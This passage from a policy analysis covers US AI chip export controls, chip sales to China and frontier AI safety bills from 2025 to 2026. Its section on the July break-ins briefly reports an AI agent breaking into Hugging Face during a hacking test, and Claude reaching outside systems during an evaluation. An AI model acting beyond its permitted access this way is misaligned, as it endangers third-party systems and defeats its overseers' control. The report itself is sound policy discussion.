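The White House said 7 per cent would likely come to hundreds of thousands of chips, which assumes a company with roughly three million or more. The cap was a bargaining tool as much as a limit, because Poland could have had its data centre, but only after its government signed an agreement or a giant American company decided to build there.

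### Security conditions

Both kinds of trusted status came with detailed security conditions. By January 2026, an operator had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to check this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

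People who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not enter these data centres unescorted, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Operators also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies, which would have kept Huawei out.

To track where chips were, BIS required operators to report their stocks twice a year and applicants for national status to show that they could tell whether chips had left the country. One method BIS suggested was to measure how long signals take to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server, since a long delay would suggest that someone had moved the chips.

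The conditions for storing advanced model weights were even stricter. Operators had to keep the weights on machines that held nobody else's data and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the whole model in six months or less at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months takes a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second.

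Trusted operators needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the allied countries, or to rent chips for such training to companies based outside those countries. Without permission, they could still run finished models for customers anywhere outside the embargoed group, and could adapt an existing model using up to a quarter of the operations used in its original training.

### Unpublished model weights

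The new control on model weights covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient's parent company was outside the allied group. A company from the allied group could still keep the weights in its own data centre in a country outside the group, such as Poland, if the data centre met the security standards. BIS also exempted these companies' regular foreign employees from the deemed export requirement for weights, so an AI developer in California did not need a licence for each foreign engineer.

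Another foreign direct product rule extended the control to foreign developers. If a French company had trained such a model in Paris on H100s, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil.

BIS exempted weights that a developer had published, and it let the threshold rise as published models improved. If the best published model was as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, private models trained with fewer operations also became exempt. This makes sense if the aim is to deny China something it cannot already download. It was odd as a safety measure, because an American developer that needed a licence to give its private weights to a Brazilian hospital could post the same weights online for everyone, including the Chinese military, without one.

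The security conditions came closer to a frontier safety rule, because protecting a model's weights from theft reduces the danger from the model no matter who might steal it. But they did not apply to a developer that trained and stored its models in its home country and did not seek trusted status.

### The case for the rule

When controls cover only some countries, smugglers tend to use the others. After BIS extended its licence requirement to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that controls on another set of countries would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. The prediction was fairly accurate, since BIS cited a risk of diversion when it added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to its licensing list in November 2026.

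A worldwide licence requirement would have ended this chase from country to country, though it would not have stopped smuggling. Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping a small order if it contained about 200 H100s or more, but a smuggler could still have set up several companies with no visible common owner and ordered 1,700 chips a year for each.

Officials also wanted the most advanced training to stay in places they trusted. The White House argued that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run on American systems. A senior official quoted in Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) called the American lead in AI models fragile. A foreign government can seize a data centre on its territory or put pressure on its staff, and moving a large cluster is slow and expensive. These are good reasons to care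 where companies build, even in friendly countries, because a government can change sides during a data centre's lifetime.

The limited supply of chips gave the United States bargaining power over security. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), the rule was meant to set the export and security terms for the market that would produce the world's most powerful AI systems. Most foreign companies would follow an American security guideline they might otherwise ignore if doing so gave them access to 320,000 chips.

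### The coalition against it

Defense One reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation. Oracle, an American cloud company, opposed it too. Chipmakers had objected to earlier controls, but they had many more allies this time because the rule limited sales to most of the world.

Nvidia and AMD argued that the caps could push countries to buy Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. His objection deserves some weight because Microsoft was one of the few companies large enough to benefit from universal status.

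In the short run, the threat of Chinese competition was probably exaggerated. Huawei's Ascend chips were the main alternative, and Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that users complained of poor connections between the chips. But governments plan data centres years ahead, so a country that expected to reach its cap in 2027 had a reason to start working with another supplier in 2025, even an inferior one. Harithas also suggested that middle-group countries might band together and follow a "Third Way".

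The European Commission objected to the rule's division of EU countries, which its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". The practical harm would have been limited, because a Polish company could have rented chips in Germany for almost anything except training the most advanced models. The White House said it had chosen allies with strong technology protection and compatible interests, but it did not explain in its fact sheet why Spain met that standard and Portugal did not.

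Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stood to lose more than most countries. The licences they had needed since 2023 had no national cap. Under the new rule, a Gulf state planning a very large data centre would have needed an agreement with Washington, trusted status for its own company or a willing American operator. Supporters could argue that such conditions mattered most in the Gulf, because many chips would go there and the governments had close ties to China.

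The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the control on models, telling BIS that limiting their spread would cut American developers off from the worldwide usage data they need for research. The objection is weak because the rule let foreigners use American models over a network and did not cover published weights.

Critics had a stronger argument that the rule was too complex. It took up 41 pages of the Federal Register and required sellers to know the buyer's country group and ultimate parent company, and sometimes how much computing power other suppliers had shipped to the buyer. The small-order exemption would have spared most buyers the licensing process, but it still required sellers to collect certificates and send reports.

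### The decision of May 2025

David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, posted on 8 May that "to win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go," according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). He argued that the rule restricted the spread of American technology around the world. Biden's officials had wanted to protect America's lead by controlling where the chips went, but Sacks wanted to extend it by selling more of them.

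On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a replacement that would share the technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries.

The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced its rescission, though many reports treated it as gone. Crowell & Moring (2025) wrote that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule, but Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) more accurately said that the department had "initiated a rescission". BIS removed the text only in November 2026, through a rule mainly about remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*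 quotes a statement in that rule that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". During those 18 months, exporters who ignored the caps were relying on an official promise that BIS could have withdrawn.

On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued three guidance documents against China:

- A policy statement warned companies about supplying chips for training Chinese AI models.
- Advice to industry listed warning signs that a buyer might divert chips. Crowell & Moring told clients that ignoring the list could count against them in a later enforcement case.
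- A notice on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips said that their use or sale could violate US law, even by a foreign company outside the United States. BIS relied on a general ban on dealing in goods that someone has made or exported in breach of the regulations.

The administration dropped only the export controls that restricted American cloud companies and buyers in friendly countries, and it added warnings about Chinese companies and their chips.

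### The Gulf deals

President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week. According to Capacity Media, Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies announced major deals to supply Saudi Arabia hours after the change. The administration planned to negotiate with each country how many chips it could have, instead of setting general caps.

In July 2025 Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an order stating that the United States must ensure the worldwide adoption of its AI technologies, standards and governance models. The Biden White House had also wanted the world to depend on American AI, but had tried to achieve this by placing conditions on access.

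Negotiating case by case allowed the administration to ask for things that had little to do with security. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required the buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. A published rule with the same terms for everyone would have made such bargains harder.

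The Commerce Department also considered applying this approach generally. A draft rule from February 2026 would have given fast approval to shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Larger buyers would have had to get prior authorization and accept American inspections. For a company with 200,000 or more of the chips in one country, the draft called for investment in the United States and talks between governments. The department withdrew the draft in March without explanation, and an official told Reuters it had been only an early draft. Like the diffusion rule, it included government assurances and a route for small orders, but it had no national caps.

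In July 2026 BIS gave the United Arab Emirates easier terms. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that most advanced chip shipments to the country still need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, but that buyers on an approved list can receive them without one. This exemption resembles the diffusion rule's trusted status, but BIS granted it to a favoured country instead of offering it to the whole middle group.

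### Rivalry and the other explanations

The Biden administration cited the race with China to justify the diffusion rule, and the Trump administration cited the same race when it dropped the rule. Rivalry with China was therefore not enough to keep a binding chip rule in place. The burden on American companies and buyers in friendly countries may not have been the deciding reason for the rescission, because the change of president and the rule's bad timing also made it harder to keep.

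The change of president contributed to the rescission. Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, and Kessler attacked the diffusion rule as Biden's attempt to impose his "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". The control on model weights was rescinded with the rest of the rule, although DLA Piper (2025) had suggested that keeping frontier models from foreign adversaries might be a rare area of agreement between the two administrations. The Gulf deals also suited Trump, who preferred bargaining with individual countries.

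The rule was easy to drop because it came so late. Companies did not yet have to comply, so none had built its business around the rule or spent heavily to meet its conditions. Universal status might eventually have led the largest cloud companies to support the rule, since smaller rivals would have struggled to meet the same standards.

But other rules from Biden's last weeks survived. BIS issued its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, after Trump's election, and they stayed in force. The Trump administration also kept a rule on foundries and packaging firms that BIS had issued in the same week as the diffusion rule, and tightened it in November 2026. Both rules were aimed mainly at Chinese companies, which suggests that the diffusion rule was rescinded more because of whom it targeted than because of when it was issued. The comparison is imperfect, since the surviving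 rules also took effect sooner and required less of companies outside the chip industry.

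## Selling the H20 and H200 to China, 2025 to 2026

Within months of dropping the diffusion rule, the Trump administration began granting exceptions to the chip controls on China in exchange for Chinese minerals, and later for money.

### The H20, restricted in April and released in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China or to any company with a Chinese parent. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

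The October 2023 rule had restricted neither feature. BIS restricted them through private "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD instead of publishing a new limit.

Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll* (2025) reports that Nvidia eventually wrote down $4.5 billion and had to forgo another $2.5 billion of planned shipments that quarter. AMD expected the restriction on its China chip, the MI308, to cost it about $800 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company could not weaken this generation of chips any further to comply.

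The restriction lasted three months. On 14 July, the week after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve its H20 licences. AMD soon announced a similar promise for the MI308. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, connects the reversal to a trade truce in which China agreed to release more rare-earth minerals and Washington lifted several export controls. Trump's team had insisted during the talks that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

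### The 15 per cent share

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling these chips in China. Trump described the deal as making Huang "pay us as a country something". Trump's spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out whether it was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*.

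Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors at the end of August that the government had published no regulation requiring the company to pay it 15 per cent of H20 revenue. She thought H20 sales might reach $2 billion to $5 billion that quarter if restrictions eased. In the filing that followed, Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 revenue under the new licences, according to the summary in Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025). The government's share would be about $7.5 million.

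Beijing was now the main obstacle to sales. Chinese state media called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", and the government told companies not to buy it. Nvidia reportedly stopped making the chip.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, and that AMD and Intel could expect the same approach. The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. Eight months earlier, the administration had judged the H20 too dangerous to export without a licence.

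BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its rule on case-by-case review, which set the TPP limit at 21,000. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under that limit. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have based the limit on an existing product, as it did with the A100 in 2022.

The rule also capped a company's exports of a given chip to China at half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States since the chip's launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security expressed this cap in units in its explanation and in TPP in the rule itself, but the two are equivalent for a single product. Because the cap counted past sales, a chip that had sold well in the United States started with a large allowance. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that the rule could let China buy nearly 900,000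 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year.

The exporter also had to describe the buyer's physical security, list any remote users from China and seven other countries, and confirm that no military user would get access. If the buyer rented out computing power, the exporter had to verify that the buyer would not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agreed. Taken literally, this condition would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing a model it had trained on H200s.

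These promises are hard to check. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that a buyer can move chips once they are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms, saying they were detailed and that Nvidia "must live with" them.

### Approved but mostly not delivered

The public did not learn how BIS had used its discretion until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them. That is close to the whole allowance that Khawam describes.

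Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, half from each company. The ride-hailing firm Didi could buy almost 100,000, more than Alibaba's 75,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) notes that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The four accounted for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that it had followed its January rule.

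None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, according to records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". Deliveries then increased. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the three months to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. It did not say how much of this came from the H200 itself.

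Beijing again held up most of the trade. In December it had told technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and it later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring the buyers to buy Chinese chips as well. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter.

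On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import restrictions would explain it, but so would political pressure at home.

### Deny China chips or keep it dependent

Huang, who has made the fullest case for selling, argues that China can make AI chips and will carry on with or without American ones. He says that keeping Nvidia out gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and with it the money and experience to compete abroad. Selling would keep Chinese developers writing software for American hardware, so popular Chinese models such as DeepSeek's would run best on it wherever people use them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, added that American chips inside Chinese AI systems would give Washington leverage. Kessler made a milder argument in the Bureau of Industry and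 Security's (2026) announcement of the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Opponents of the sales think computing power is what China lacks most. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that a shortage of advanced chips was the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese experts agreed. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 per cent at most, mainly because of the shortage. McGuire wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China because he thought no permissive policy could be both enforceable and safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amodei and Huang both had a commercial interest in the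 policy, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would get the chips and Huang's company would earn money from selling them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an H200 sold in China would replace a Chinese chip or add to the supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia takes no customers from it and China ends up with more computing power. That seems to have been the case in 2026, when Chinese companies wanted millions of chips and domestic factories could not keep up. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese factories will eventually produce more, and developers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips may be reluctant to switch.

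But this strategy works only if China is willing to depend on American chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already has a policy of self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies improve. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, said openly that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". The United States had also been an unreliable supplier, cutting off the H20 without warning. The leverage Sacks wanted comes from the ability to stop sales, but each time the United States stops them, Chinese buyers have another reason to find other suppliers.

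McGuire read Beijing's refusal differently, as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Both readings could be right, because China could protect Huawei's sales while holding out for a better offer. After it turned down the H20, it was offered the H200.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both sides for treating chips as a prize, even though developers can also improve their models through more efficient methods. It adds that the reversals make planning harder for allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

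### Can the government charge for a licence?

The 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Constitution separately bans taxes on goods "exported from any State". The two payments run into these prohibitions in different ways:

| | H20 deal, August 2025 | H200 arrangement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 15% of revenue from China | 25% tariff on the chips' value |
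| Legal form | Agreement with the companies | Import tariff set by proclamation |
| Route of the chips | Taiwan to China | Taiwan to the United States to China |
| Main legal problem | Ban on licence fees | Ban on licence fees, ban on export taxes, limits of tariff law |

The H20 deal had no evident basis in any statute. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, called its legal authority "murky" in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The constitutional ban on export taxes was less of a problem because the chips went to China from Taiwan and may not have counted as exports from an American state, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* explains.

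To put a tariff on H200s bound for China, the administration used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia's sales to China normally involved no American import to tax. The January rule required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, which meant they had to be imported. BIS offered the easier review only for shipments from the United States because the tariff would not have applied to H200s sent directly from Taiwan.

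The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumers and public bodies, and the Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether anyone except exporters to China would pay. If only they pay, the tariff looks like a licence fee, and possibly a tax on exports. Defenders could answer that the government collects it on import, that it might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making the chips in America. They could also cite the Supreme Court's observation, in a February 2026 decision, that section 232 authorizes tariffs.

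In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) considers both payments plainly illegal. She argues that courts can hear a challenge despite the 2018 Act's limits on lawsuits, because the ban on fees is a clear command that BIS has broken. The case against the tariff also seems strong, because the administration required the import it taxes. But no court had interpreted the ban on fees by March 2026.

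Someone would also have to sue, and Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing them licences. Dong suggests that rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers or states that lose tax revenue could bring a case. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

### A control with a price

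The licence requirement bound Nvidia in one sense, since the company wrote off $4.5 billion on chips it had already made or ordered but could not legally ship. Paying did not guarantee a sale, and by May 2026 BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to export. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

The controls did badly on the fourth test of a binding rule, which is whether the official in charge can easily waive it. The administration changed its policy for whole classes of chips three times in nine months without asking Congress. In July 2025 the government promised H20 licences as part of a bargain over minerals, before anyone had announced a payment, so money was not essential to changing the policy.

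However, payment makes the problem worse. Laboratory tests and checks on buyers are at least meant to reduce the danger of a sale, but a chip can train the same military model whether or not Nvidia has paid 25 per cent on it. The Progressive Policy Institute argued that officials should decide such cases on the best security analysis available, and that considering revenue corrupts the decision. A government that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve more, and a reason to keep the licence requirement, because without it companies would have nothing to pay for. The revenue could therefore help keep the control legally binding on chip companies while weakening its effect, because the president can in effect sell permission to export.

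### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have reduced this discretion by requiring chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version of the annual defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Huang had told reporters at the Capitol that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States.

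A few weeks later, BIS adopted a similar priority in its January rule, which protected American customers' orders and their share of factory capacity. The White House evidently did not object to putting American buyers first. But BIS could remove its condition at any time, while only Congress could have repealed the GAIN AI Act.

The bill came up again on 3 December 2026, when Huang told a Senate hearing that the most powerful chips should go to American companies. Banks, who by then backed the stricter AI OVERWATCH Act, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. According to Bloomberg's Eastland, Huang said he did not remember calling that bill detrimental and did not know its details.

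## Frontier safety rules since January 2025

Congress passed no frontier safety law between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and 4 December 2026. But California and New York placed binding duties on the largest AI developers, and much of the argument in Washington was about whether to override such state laws.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Scott Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to the Californian law.

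| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
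| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company decides how much risk is too much, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow its published plan. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law lets officials stop a release.

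Both laws create a legal duty backed by a sanction and, like SB 1047, are harder to waive than the chip controls. The sanction is small, though, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal lawmakers who later tried to displace the bill grouped it with the California and New York laws.

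CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This makes the states' record less impressive than it first looks. But turning existing practices into legal duties still matters, because a company losing ground to a rival may be tempted to drop a voluntary practice.

### The moratorium and the December order

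In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban so that states that kept regulating AI would risk losing some federal broadband money. Supporters said differing state rules would slow American companies competing with China. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

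Opposition was less unanimous than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal only after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose. Still, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House but could not pass pre-emption, even in a bill the president badly wanted.

An attempt to put pre-emption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order describes the United States as racing adversaries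 for supremacy in AI. Trump named China when he signed it and said companies could not compete if they needed approval from 50 states.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's campaign. In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast described the campaign as stalled in the courts.

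Competition with China was a weak argument against SB 53 in particular, because publishing a safety plan hardly delays a model. Conflicting rules in fifty states could be a real burden, but only three states had passed frontier safety bills by mid-2026, and California and New York had deliberately made theirs similar.

### A voluntary order and a binding draft

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a major change in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Trump officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. On 2 June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models for cyber risks.

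Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main safety duties, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), resembled California's and applied to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold. The draft went further by requiring licensed independent auditors to check every six months that a company was following its safety framework. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day.

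In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. This ban and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The trade satisfied few people outside the sponsors' group and the industry. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling, which would forbid states to add stricter rules. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, opposed the draft for similar reasons. Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful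 overall because its pre-emption was so broad.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Here the China race argument was about who should write the rules, since the bill she was supporting would have put binding federal duties on AI developers.

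### The July break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of the agent's hacking ability. Anthropic soon disclosed that Claude had also reached outside systems during an evaluation. In a blog post quoted by CFO Dive, Anthropic said Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were off limits. Even if that is true, Claude might do the same again when someone writes a careless prompt.

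On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The break-ins changed how supporters argued for the bill, but they cannot explain why it existed, because the draft came first. In a statement released by Trahan's office that week, Houchin cited the OpenAI incident and said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Seven weeks earlier, Houchin had mentioned China as a reason to limit regulation.

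### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
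| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an annual audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

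The bill measures spending as well as revenue over the previous three years, so it would cover a laboratory that had spent billions on AI but earned only $60 million. California's main duties would not apply to that laboratory.

A verification organisation would have access to unredacted company records at any time. It would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. The summary does not make a good assessment a condition of release. The organisation would have to refer a case to the Commerce Secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have 72 hours to do so.

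The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, even if the company was using it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the government could restrict a model for about four and a half months before it had to make a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

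This would be a much stronger rule than any state has passed. Its ordinary penalty is also heavier, since a company that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. The bill is less well protected against waiver. A new under secretary could release some companies from their duties by issuing a regulation that raises the spending, revenue and computing thresholds, but would first have to take public comments, which BIS need not do for chip rules. A Secretary who disliked the emergency power could also never use it.

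The sponsors narrowed pre-emption to the subjects the bill regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft. But the clause was still aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this odd, because the bill creates a confidential channel that employees could use to report dangers.

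On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agent was taking a test and used an unreleased model.

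Neither bill moved quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that other parts of the June draft, split into 11 bills, cleared the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo said the argument he heard against safety rules was competition with China. In response, he planned a bill to let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

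### Developers ask for rules, within limits

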